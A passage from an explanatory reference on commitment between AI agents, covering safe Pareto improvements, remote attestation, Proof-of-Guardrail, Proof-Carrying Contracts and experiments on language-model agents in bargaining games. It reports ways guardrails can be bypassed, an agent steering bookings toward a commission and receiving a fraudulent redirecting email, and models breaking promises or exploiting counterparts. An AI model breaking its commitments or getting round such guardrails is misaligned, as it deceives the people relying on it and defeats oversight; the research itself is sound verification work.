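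1. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, run the default program against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs replace that result with the same improvement, play Alice's part in the improvement.
4. Otherwise, play the default action.

If both agents add the same replacement rule to their default programs, the change is a safe Pareto improvement. But they still have to pick the same replacement, so the selection problem remains. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a fixed selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap is better for one agent without being worse for the other. Otherwise, the default result stands.

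In an example that Macé and colleagues call the Costly War, two countries, Alice and Bob, can divide a territory worth 100 points in any way they like. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that leaves each with −50 on average. They can also settle on outcomes between war and a full division, for instance by leaving part of the territory unused. Suppose their default programs clash, but Alice's program accepts any improvement on war that gives Bob at most 30, and Bob's accepts any that gives Alice at most 20. The best outcome that both programs accept gives Alice 20 and Bob 30. Half of the territory's value goes to nobody, but both countries do far better than they would at war.

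The two sides also need a common selection rule, but this doesn't create a new source of conflict. If a rule favours Bob, Alice can narrow her set until only one outcome is left to select. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare agreeing on the rule to agreeing on a programming language.

### Why the sets must depend on the counterpart

Suppose Alice's program accepts only replacements that leave Bob with −10 or less. She considers adding (0, 0), where nobody gets the territory and nobody fights. Whether this helps her depends on Bob's program:

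- If Bob's program accepts only outcomes that give him at least 0, the original sets don't overlap and the result is war. Adding (0, 0) raises her payoff from −50 to 0.
- If Bob's program accepts any improvement on war that gives her at most 40, the original result is (40, −10). Adding (0, 0) puts a second efficient outcome in the overlap, and the selection rule may choose it, which would cost her 40 points.

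She can avoid this loss by making her set depend on Bob's program. Her program first computes what the result would be without any additions, then adds only outcomes that are at least as good for her as that result.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use a particular addition, the Pareto meet projection. It depends on the worst that each side could do in an efficient outcome. Let E be the set of efficient outcomes of the whole game, and let

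mᵢ = min over a in E of uᵢ(a).

The pair (m₁, m₂) is the Pareto meet minimum. In the Costly War, every full division of the territory is efficient, including those that give one side everything, so the minimum is (0, 0).

Alice's projection of a result a contains every outcome b that satisfies

u₁(b) ≥ max(m₁, u₁(a)) and u₂(b) = max(m₂, u₂(a)).

Every outcome in Alice's projection raises Bob to his minimum if he is below it, gives him nothing more, and leaves Alice at least as well off as before. If the result would otherwise be war, her projection contains all outcomes that give Bob 0 and her anything from 0 to 100, and Bob's contains all outcomes that give her 0 and him anything from 0 to 100. These projections share only (0, 0), so if both programs add their projections, the sets overlap and nobody fights. If the result would otherwise be (40, −10), the projections meet at (40, 0), which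 brings Bob up to 0 without making Alice worse off.

Alice has a reason not to offer Bob more than this. Suppose she demands the whole territory but would accept an equal split after a clash. Bob gets 0 if he concedes and 50 if he refuses, so he refuses. If she instead accepts only outcomes that leave him with 0, he gains nothing by refusing.

### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem of DiGiovanni and colleagues covers any two programs that are each optimal given their owner's beliefs but leave someone below the Pareto meet minimum, which is what each side would get in its least-preferred efficient outcome. If each agent adds its projection to its program's set, both programs are still optimal given the same beliefs, and each side gets at least that minimum. The argument is that, for either agent, the addition changes nothing if the other program accepts none of the added outcomes,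 and leads to a result at least as good for both if it accepts some.

This shows only that adding the projection does not leave an agent worse off, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an agent accepts additional outcomes when it expects to do equally well with or without them. Outcomes must vary continuously, so that the projections always exist. If every new outcome is at least as good for both sides as the selection rule's earlier choice, the rule must not pick something worse for either side. The agents must know each other's payoffs, commit independently and find each other's commitments fully credible. Macé and colleagues add that an agent must either regard its own choice as negligible evidence about the other's or ignore such evidence. The theorem therefore does not cover agents that avoid clashes because they expect others to reason as they do.

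The value of the guarantee depends on the game. In one example in the table, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Their employers prefer different slots, but both would accept a third.

| Game | Efficient outcomes | Result of a clash | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly War | Every full division of 100 | −50, −50 | 0, 0 |
| Demand game with demands of 40, 50 and 60 | 40, 60; 50, 50; 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 40, 40 |
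| Choosing a meeting time | 3, 1; 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Demand game with any demand from 0 to 100 | Every full division of 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, the guarantee adds nothing, because a clash is no worse than giving the other side everything. It doesn't help in Fearon's example either, because each side would rather fight over the $100 than surrender all of it. The guarantee protects agents only from conflicts that leave someone worse off than surrender would. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where each side would rather yield to any demand than see both annihilated.

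### Why the agents may get no more than the minimum

In the Costly War, the guarantee saves each side 50 points, but (0, 0) still wastes the whole territory. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that no better bound holds for all beliefs that satisfy their assumptions. Suppose Alice is almost certain that after a clash Bob's program will accept an outcome that gives her all 100 points. Her best choice is then to hold out for it. If Bob expects the same of Alice's program, he holds out too, so each program offers the other 0 and they end at (0, 0).

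More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help, even if every round must make both sides strictly better off. Suppose there are ten rounds, and Alice believes that by the last one Bob will very probably let her have at least 99 points. She concedes as little as she can, allowing him 0.1 points after one round, 0.2 after two and 1 after ten. If Bob believes the same about her and concedes at the same rate, they finish with 1 point each. With suitable beliefs, the final gain can be arbitrarily small.

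### What each agent must be able to check

Alice's program has to check whether Bob's program renegotiates, what his default program would do against hers and which replacements his program accepts. It also has to check how his program would have responded if hers had been different. Suppose Bob's program demands 60. Alice can't tell from this whether it would have demanded only 50 from a program that didn't offer to renegotiate. If it would have, Bob is using her offer to get more out of her. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the ability to verify such counterfactual behaviour important to the whole construction.

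Alice can't tell from Bob's past conduct whether her offer to renegotiate changes his response, because in each negotiation she sees only how he responds to the choice she made. If she has his complete code, she can run it against versions of her own program with and without the offer. The Center wants to find out whether surrogate goals could remove the need for complete code. If Alice let an AI with a surrogate goal do all her bargaining, Bob might only have to verify the change in its goals.

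In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements that require less inspection. They use promises that the other side can check by observing the game, such as not taking certain actions. In another of their designs, which the Center summarises, the agents first commit to what each result of a separate "token game" will mean for the real game, then play the token game. Detecting a broken promise afterwards is easier than reading a program, but it protects Alice only if something deters Bob from breaking his.

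### The assumption that nobody punishes the offer

The guarantee also depends on what Alice believes about Bob's response. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume she is certain that a program that never renegotiates will treat her renegotiation program exactly as it would treat her default program. They also assume she is certain that, if she adds only her projection, a program that does renegotiate won't withdraw any outcome it would otherwise have accepted. They argue that the projection never gives Bob more than he would get by conceding completely, so he has no reason to become more demanding.

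Lukas Finnveden, who contributed to the Center's research agenda, pointed out a flaw in this argument. Alice's extended program offers the fallback to every program that renegotiates in this way, however aggressively, so Bob has little to lose by insisting on more.

For example, suppose that after a clash in the Costly War, Bob can be sure of a replacement that gives Alice 80 and him 20. He thinks there is an even chance that her program would let him have 60, but he has to fix his terms without knowing. If her program makes no fallback offer and he insists on 60, he risks war and averages

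0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−50) = 5,

so he settles for 20. If her program does offer the fallback, he can insist on 60 and accept (0, 0) if that fails, which averages 30. He therefore writes a program that settles for 20 when there is no fallback and insists on 60 when there is one. If Alice's program wouldn't have let him have 60, her offer has reduced her own payoff from 80 to 0.

The proposed repair is to make the offer conditional, so that Alice's program adds the projection only if Bob's program doesn't become more demanding because of it. In the example, Bob would settle for 20, because insisting on 60 would again risk war and give him an average of 5. The Center thinks the repair looks straightforward, but as of July 2026 the repair was still a sketch without a formal proof. Macé and colleagues originally called the assumptions about beliefs mild, but in a revision that month they called them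 arguably strong.

Another objection, which the Center credits to Finnveden and James Faville, would still apply after the repair. Agents may avoid using detailed information about their counterparts, because an agent that adapts to details is easier to exploit. They might instead respond to a crude fact, such as whether the counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all. An agent that never uses them could then bargain harder against every agent that does, whatever conditions that agent attaches to its offers.

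It is also uncertain what happens if one agent commits first. In unpublished work, the Center found that the core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitments, but the Center has not yet checked this carefully, and committing first could change the incentives.

### When cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

Agents may choose higher demands because they expect a safe Pareto improvement to protect them, even though the improvement itself doesn't raise the demands it starts from. In the mixed equilibrium of the demand game, Alice and Bob each demand 60 a third of the time and average 40. If a clash gave each of them 40 instead of nothing, and they kept to the same demands, each would average about 44. But demanding 60 would then never yield less than demanding 40, and would sometimes yield more. If both always demanded 60, they would always clash and get 40 each, the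 same as their original average. And if they met an agent that doesn't renegotiate, their higher demands would make a clash that leaves both sides with nothing more likely.

Bob will therefore want to know how Alice chose her demand. The Center proposes two conditions he might impose. Participation independence means that her demand is the same as it would have been if he hadn't taken part. Suppose Bob will demand 60, and a clash gives each side 40 if he takes part and nothing if he doesn't. The table shows his payoff.

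| Alice's demand | Bob takes part | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in either case | 60 | 60 |
| 60 in either case | 40 | 0 |
| 60 if he takes part, 40 if he stays out | 40 | 60 |

Alice's counterpart can't lose by taking part as long as her demand doesn't depend on whether he does. If she demands more from participants, he does better to stay out. In the renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues, demands don't depend on participation, because the agents choose their default programs independently and each program makes its default demand whether or not the other agent takes part.

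Foreknowledge independence is stricter. It requires Alice's demand to be the same as if she had known beforehand that Bob wouldn't take part. Suppose she demands 60 whether or not he takes part, but only because she expects him to take part, and would have demanded 40 if she had known that he wouldn't. This satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Once she has committed, Bob prefers to take part, because he gets 40 instead of nothing. But he would have got 60 if she had expected him to stay out, so he has a reason to become known as an agent that always refuses to take part.

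The Center admits that the exact argument for foreknowledge independence is unclear, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that Alice's demands stay the same when she plans to use a safe Pareto improvement, so her plan doesn't make conflict more likely if other agents turn out not to take part. Oesterheld has raised a related worry that someone who intends to hand their resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime because they count on that protection.

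If foreknowledge independence is necessary, an agent may have to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal would suffer if someone carried out a surrogate threat, so it has a reason to moderate its demands. If it sets its demands first, it can expect the later goal to divert threats from what it currently cares about.

Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. In one of the Center's examples, they forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing an AI to adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't consult anyone.

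## How can the commitment of a real AI agent be checked?

A renegotiation program protects Alice only if she can find out what Bob's program does. Duclaux and colleagues use the word "program" broadly enough to cover a model's weights, but the programs in their Lean proofs are short formal expressions. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, a system prompt, and the text it has been given so far. Nobody can currently tell from the weights what such a model will demand in a negotiation.

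Even complete access to an agent's weights would not be enough to verify its commitment. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying the weights doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. Its owner can also change its system prompt without changing the weights, or run many copies at once, in which case binding one copy leaves the others free.

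Alice therefore needs to check something simpler than the model itself. She can check the code around the model, the actions available to it, or a joint rule that both agents have accepted. These checks matter most when the agents are strangers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) observes that no central authority governs the agents in open environments, so no organisation can rely on its own controls alone.

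### Checking which code is running

Suppose Bob publishes the source code of an agent that never demands more than 50. Alice can read the code, but she can't see whether Bob's server is running it. She can check this through remote attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a report of which code the machine is running. The report comes from a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system.

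Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure for a public program f:

1. Bob loads f into the protected area. The hardware computes a measurement m, which is a hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program receives an input x and produces an output r. It may also use secret data that Bob has supplied.
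3. The program requests a report containing m and the value d = Hash(x, r).
4. The platform signs the report with a key that Bob cannot access.
5. Alice computes m herself from the published code and d from the input and output she has seen. She compares both with the report and checks the signature against the platform's published key.

If everything matches, Alice knows that f produced r from x, although she never sees Bob's secret data.

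A genuine report can still mislead Alice if it comes from a different machine than the one she is connected to. Sardar (2026) found this weakness in a draft protocol for attested connections, which did not cryptographically tie the report to the connection. An attacker could therefore relay a report from a machine running the right code while Alice was connected to another. Sardar proposes fixing this by attesting after the connection has been set up.

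### What Proof-of-Guardrail proves

Developers often claim that a guardrail, a filter that blocks unsafe responses or actions, screens what their agents do. Jin and colleagues used remote attestation to check this claim. In their system, the measured program contains an open-source guardrail and passes on everything the agent reads and writes. The agent enters after the measurement as secret data, so the developer can keep its system prompt private.

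The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as the model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the protected area. To test it, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. Verification detected every change.

Running inside the protected area made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. Hosting cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the agent. The protected area costs more mainly because it has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory.

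Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and find ways to get harmful responses past it. If the measured program has a security flaw, the agent might run commands inside the protected area and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's private part to text that can't execute, such as prompts.

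In this design, the model runs outside the protected area, at a company that the program contacts over the internet. The measured code shows which service the program calls, but Alice has to trust that service to run the model it claims to run. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) finds that this limit is more general. Protecting an agent's core doesn't automatically protect its tools, outside storage or messages to other agents, and no established framework yet covers all of these parts together.

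Alice also has to trust the platform that signs the report, here Amazon. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that have extracted secrets from protected areas by observing cache timing, the processor's speculative execution, or memory access patterns. Cryptographic methods can compute on hidden data without trusting the hardware, but Forough and colleagues put their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which is impractical for large interactive models. By comparison, Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of at most 7% for protected computing on one generation of Nvidia chips.

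In bargaining, attestation also leaves Bob free to shut down the attested program and answer with another one, because each report covers a single response. He would have no valid report for the new answer, but that restrains him only if Alice ignores answers without reports. Attestation would bind him more firmly if the attested program held something he needed to act, such as the only key to his account.

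### From escrow to smart contracts

Escrow restricts what an agent can do, so nobody has to examine how it decides. A third party holds money and releases it when an agreed condition is met. In the trust game, Alice could put her investment in escrow until Bob had honoured it. Bob would then gain nothing by betraying her, but someone would still have to establish whether he had honoured the investment.

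A smart contract replaces the holder of the money with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The program could run the deposit scheme for the Prisoner's Dilemma without a court if the blockchain records who defected. If the defection happens off the blockchain, the contract needs an oracle, an outside source that reports facts to it, and the agents must trust that oracle. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), decentralised commitment mechanisms also introduce security and integrity risks.

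### Following one call through a Proof-Carrying Contract

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends this kind of control to actions outside a blockchain, such as bookings and emails. An agent must prove that each action respects the contract before the action can run. A program called the Airlock checks the proof, holds the money and documents that the contract covers, and is the agent's only way to affect the outside world. The software is open, and both parties use remote attestation to check that the right version is running.

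In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agency's fee of €300 is in escrow. One booking then proceeds as follows:

1. The Airlock reads the current state of the task and publishes the part that the agent may see. Nothing has been spent, and Hotel Aurora has a recorded rating of 8.
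2. The agent asks to book the Aurora for one night at no more than €900, and attaches a proof written in Lean.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish, so the agent can't substitute an easier statement.
4. A small proof checker examines the proof.
5. If the proof is valid and still up to date, the Airlock makes the booking once and records €900 as committed. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason for the rejection.

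Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the contract, and let v be what the agent can see. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to a model of the tool, a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′. For every active state s that satisfies C and looks like v to the agent, the proof must establish two things:

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′.
- C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

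The first condition excludes calls that the model doesn't describe. Without it, those calls would pass automatically because there would be no outcomes to check. The second condition covers the whole duration of the call, including anything the agent cannot see. Because finding a proof takes time, the proof must also cover changes that may occur while the agent works on it, up to a limit that the agent states in its request.

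The agency's agent first tries to book another hotel, the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Belvedere has no rating yet, so the statement is false and no valid proof exists. A rating tool then gives it 5, and asking again returns the same recorded answer. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock can reject these calls without recognising the commission or the fraud. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family.

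DupocBot has to find a proof about its counterpart's entire program. Here the agent supplies the proof, which concerns only one action, so the agent's reasoning can remain hidden and unpredictable.

### What the contract's guarantee assumes

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the protection the parties specified holds from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent tries. If the contract includes a deadline, the Airlock begins settlement or termination by then. The proof rests on seven assumptions.

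| Assumption | An example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | It contains a bug |
| The model of each tool covers everything a call can do | A payment service adds a fee that the model omits |
| The contract starts properly and stays within its terms between calls | The Airlock starts a refund too late to meet the deadline |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes a call after the proof has passed |
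| The records describe the world correctly | The records list a booking as current after the hotel cancels it |
| The clauses express the protection the parties want | The flight and the hotel are for different dates |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | It can also delete emails directly |

None of these assumptions requires a well-behaved agent. However, it may be hard to make the clauses match what the parties want, because a proof can't show that the parties wrote down the right agreement. For judgements like whether a hotel suits a family, the parties can appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as true. A hotel could then write its description to get a favourable verdict from that model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing proposed experts on borderline and adversarial examples before signing.

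The published work includes a Lean formalisation of the framework and its code, but no measurements of how often agents find the necessary proofs in time or how much effort it takes to write a contract. If proofs are too hard to find, the agent remains bound by its commitment but gets little done.

The limits on spending and the passport are unconditional commitments. The family's payment is conditional because it depends on what the agency's agent has accomplished, much like Alice's promise to cooperate if Bob has already done so. In program equilibrium, each side's action depends on the other's commitment. A contract that governed both agents might achieve this, but Ciliberto and colleagues leave contracts with several agents to a second paper. They also acknowledge that credible commitments can support harmful coordination and make threats more believable, and suggest that some contracts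 might need additional approval.

### A joint rule for agents that cannot read each other

Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* starts with agents that can't inspect each other. Each agent submits an attestation that it will cooperate or defect, and a wrapper around all the agents binds them to act on the result. Its theorem covers games with the payoff ordering of a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is already stable but cooperating alone is risky.

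In Myerson's version, a friendly player gets 50 if the other player is also friendly and nothing otherwise, while an aggressive player gets 40 if the other player is friendly and 20 otherwise. If Bob is friendly with probability p, Alice averages 50p by being friendly and 20 + 20p by being aggressive. She therefore prefers to be friendly only if p is above 2/3.

Now suppose a wrapper makes both agents cooperate if both attest that they will, and makes both defect otherwise. The payoffs become:

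| | Bob attests "cooperate" | Bob attests "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice attests "cooperate" | 50, 50 | 20, 20 |
| Alice attests "defect" | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

Attesting "cooperate" is now never worse for Alice and is sometimes better, so she doesn't need to estimate p. Ondras uses Lean to prove that the wrapper has this property in every two-player game with the stag hunt ordering and in certain games with more players. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium where no player could do better in another equilibrium without someone else doing worse.

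The proof assumes an oracle that reports truthfully what the agents are bound to do. Ondras states this assumption explicitly in Lean, with one simple example that satisfies it and one that doesn't. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which appears to describe the same code, checks that its 56 declarations depend only on Lean's standard axioms. That audit can't establish whether an outside attestation is true. The mathematics is finished, but Ondras only sketches how trusted hardware and digital credentials might supply the attestations.

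The restriction to stag hunts makes the oracle's task easier. If both agents attest "cooperate" and Bob finds a way to defect anyway, he gets 40 instead of 50. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he would get 3 instead of 2, so he would gain from a false attestation. In the demand game, the agents would first have to agree on which division counts as cooperating.

Ondras's contribution is a joint commitment between opaque agents, not the use of Lean itself. Duclaux and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs for programs that read each other's code, as does *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which covers nine such programs.

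### Committing to forget

Negotiators sometimes need to show each other information without letting the other side keep it. Schlegel and Sun illustrate this with a spy who wants to sell a list of names. The buyer won't pay before seeing the list, but has no reason to pay afterwards. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. If the buyer could commit to forgetting the list unless it paid, the seller could show the list first with much less risk.

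In the formal model, a player can take an imaginary pill called X, which makes it permanently unable to distinguish some situations it could distinguish before. The player can choose what to forget and what to keep. It remembers taking the pill, and the other players see it do so.

This could help a strong Bob who can't prove his strength without revealing his army's weak point. An inspection program inside a protected area could examine his strength and the location of the weak point, report only that he is strong, and delete the location. Alice would then offer him 71 and, without the location, would have no reason to attack, so Bob would accept inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box serves a similar purpose, but it releases information only to an agent with the agreed device.

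People can't prove that they have forgotten something. Schlegel and Sun suggest that language models could, if separate instances held the private information, checked one another's reasoning for leaks and then discarded the information inside trusted hardware. They analyse the resulting games but don't measure a working system. The scheme fails if a copy survives anywhere outside the hardware. For example, an agent that sends its text to an outside model provider can't commit the provider to deleting it. The result of the inspection also reveals information, since an offer of 71 shows that Bob is strong.

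### Which checks could support a program equilibrium

| Method | What exists | Measured cost | What still rests on trust | Commitments supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A working prototype | 25–38% slower; about 18.5 times the hosting price | The platform, the guardrail and the outside model service | Unconditional |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | A framework formalised in Lean, with published code | None reported | The tool models, the clauses and the agent's isolation | Unconditional limits, and payment conditional on completed work |
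| Lean-Verified Handshake | Proofs in Lean and a sketch of the hardware | None reported | The oracle | A conditional commitment on both sides, in stag hunts |
| Conditional Recall | A theory with examples | None reported for a complete system | The hardware, and the absence of hidden copies | Forgetting that can depend on whether a deal is made |

Remote attestation could support a wider range of conditional commitments if the attested program contained the rule for responding to the other side. Suppose Alice and Bob each run the same small program in a protected area. The program requests the other machine's report, compares the measurement in that report with its own, and demands 50 if they match and 60 if they don't. It works like CliqueBot but compares hashes instead of full program texts. The hardware supplies the program's own measurement, as the keyword MY PROGRAM does in Tennenholtz's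 language. Both measurements exist before the programs exchange any messages, so neither side has to commit first.

Comparing hashes is as fragile as comparing texts. Two teams that compile the same rule with different software may get different measurements, and their programs would then both demand 60. Each side could instead hand over its source code, which the other could check against the measurement and then analyse. DupocBot's method could work on such a program if it were short and designed to make proofs easy. The language model could still choose the words and suggest offers, but the program would have to control the final demand. The program would also have to hold the only key to whatever is at stake, because otherwise Bob could act through an unattested copy.

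A renegotiation program is harder to check this way, because Alice also has to know how Bob's program would have responded without her offer. She can work this out if the demand is set by rules written in the attested code. But if a language model inside the protected area chooses the demand, randomness in its output might hide a small difference between its responses with and without the offer.

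## How do language-model agents behave when commitments are announced, enforced or readable?

The theory in the earlier sections mostly assumes that agents work out their best reply and act on it, but language models may do neither. A model might keep a promise that doesn't bind it, or misread code that shows what its counterpart will do. In some experiments with language models, an agent can rely only on what the other agent says it will do. In others, the rules of the game enforce an agreement, or each agent can read the program that will act for the other.

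### Messages that bind nobody

In the experiments of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, four small models (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2) could send a one-sentence message before each round. They played four games:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- the stag hunt
- Snowdrift, where it is best to defect if the other agent cooperates and to cooperate if it defects
- Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other agent does

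Each game came in six settings, such as business or international relations. For every combination of model, game and setting, 100 pairs played ten rounds with messages and another 100 played without them, which made 19,200 pairs in all.

Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Of the 96 combinations, 71 showed significantly less switching with messages and five showed more. Mutual cooperation was also 26 to 30 percentage points more common with messages, depending on the game.

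These figures don't show whether the models did what they said they would do, because the measure doesn't compare actions with messages. Much of the effect also comes from two models, Qwen and Granite, which behaved oddly without messages. They changed their action more than 90% of the time, and often alternated even in the Harmony game, where they had no reason to defect. Messages reduced switching by only 14.5 percentage points in Gemma and 8.3 in Falcon.

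Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, studied a game closer to bargaining. Two agents draw on a common stock of materials to complete private projects. A project might earn an agent 50 points for three units of wood and two of stone. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any material, both get nothing, as when two demands clash in the demand game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games, some against copies of themselves and some against each other.

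When the agents' goals conflicted most, letting pairs of identical models talk cut the share of rounds in which they asked for too much from 78% to about 30%, and raised their joint reward from 18% to 63% of the maximum. The figures without talk come from far fewer games, but the difference is large at every level of conflict tested.

Even so, pairs did worse than the best joint plan, which each model could find when working alone with full information. Yao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to agents losing track of commitments they had made earlier in the conversation. Such an agent may sincerely promise to leave the stone to its partner, then forget the promise and buy the stone.

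In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) measured broken promises directly. In their game, two agents cross a board of red and blue squares, and entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. An agent that reaches the far corner gets 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it has left. The agents can promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but they can later refuse. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the others played each board once.

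On average, the agents broke 32% of these promises. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-4.1 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. A promise also counted as broken if the agent had run out of the right chips, so the rates include poor planning as well as bad faith.

### Agreements that the game enforces

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate language model turned their agreement into a list of the squares each agent would pay for. Once both had accepted the list, software made the payments, and an agent that couldn't pay scored zero. The average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games, compared with 61% without a contract.

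Agents with a contract in ordinary language did worse on those boards than agents with no contract, and both agents finished in only 46% of games. At each turn, the separate model reread the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. The agents had agreed to pay for about as many squares as in the automatic version, but in both versions the contract usually covered too few for both agents to finish, so they still had to trade during the game. Agents with a contract in ordinary language accepted half as many of these trades as agents in the automatic version. When they declined one, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% in the automatic version. The ordinary-language contract seems to have made them overestimate what they had already secured.

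*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation by testing each on the same models and games. The games were a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used in this reference, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The players were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The study ran almost every possible match-up three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

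The next table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Arrangement | What an agent can rely on | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Recent rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
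| Reputation | A new partner's recent record | 0.32 | Not computed |
| Reputation with more history | Also the records of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | Not computed |
| Mediation | A public rule that acts for every agent that delegates to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on actions, if every agent accepts them | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation comes close to a program game. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Alice delegates, she gets 2 if Bob also delegates, 1 if he chooses to defect, and 3 if he chooses to cooperate. CliqueBot gets the same three payoffs against a copy of itself, against DefectBot and against CooperateBot. Delegating is therefore never worse for Alice than choosing an action herself.

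The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent made a proposal, all agents voted, and the winning proposal took effect for those that chose to use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which is the main reason mediation did worse than contracts before selection.

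Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all these arrangements can support full cooperation in equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. The averages range from 0.23 to 0.80, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not reliably predict whether language models will reach it.

### Claims that the counterpart is bound

In the experiments with contracts and mediators, the prompt truthfully described rules that software then enforced. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,535 stories with the structure of simple games, instead added a claim to the prompt. In one story, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. In one set of tests, the prompt said that the other party had "entered into a binding legal agreement" to take the cooperative action. Another wording said the commitment was subject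 to "independent verification". The researchers tested six models, each playing both sides.

These claims raised the share of choices that produced the best total outcome by only 3 percentage points, from 62%. Game theory would predict much of this, because the prompt describes an unconditional commitment, which an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma does best to exploit. The share of choices that fit a Nash equilibrium rose by 10 points.

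The clearest harm came in Chicken, where each agent can swerve or go straight. Going straight is best if the other agent swerves, but disastrous if both go straight and crash. When models read in the prompt that their counterpart was bound to swerve, they often went straight, and the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6% to 38%. When they read only that the counterpart had announced an intention to swerve, the share rose to 26%.

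If either agent had really been unable to go straight, no crash could have happened. Each model relied on a claim about its counterpart that nothing in the game made true. A prompt of this kind only describes a commitment, so the model can't read the contract, find out who verified it or discover that the claim is false. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to being told about a binding commitment, and the crashes show how badly they can do when they can't check what they are told.

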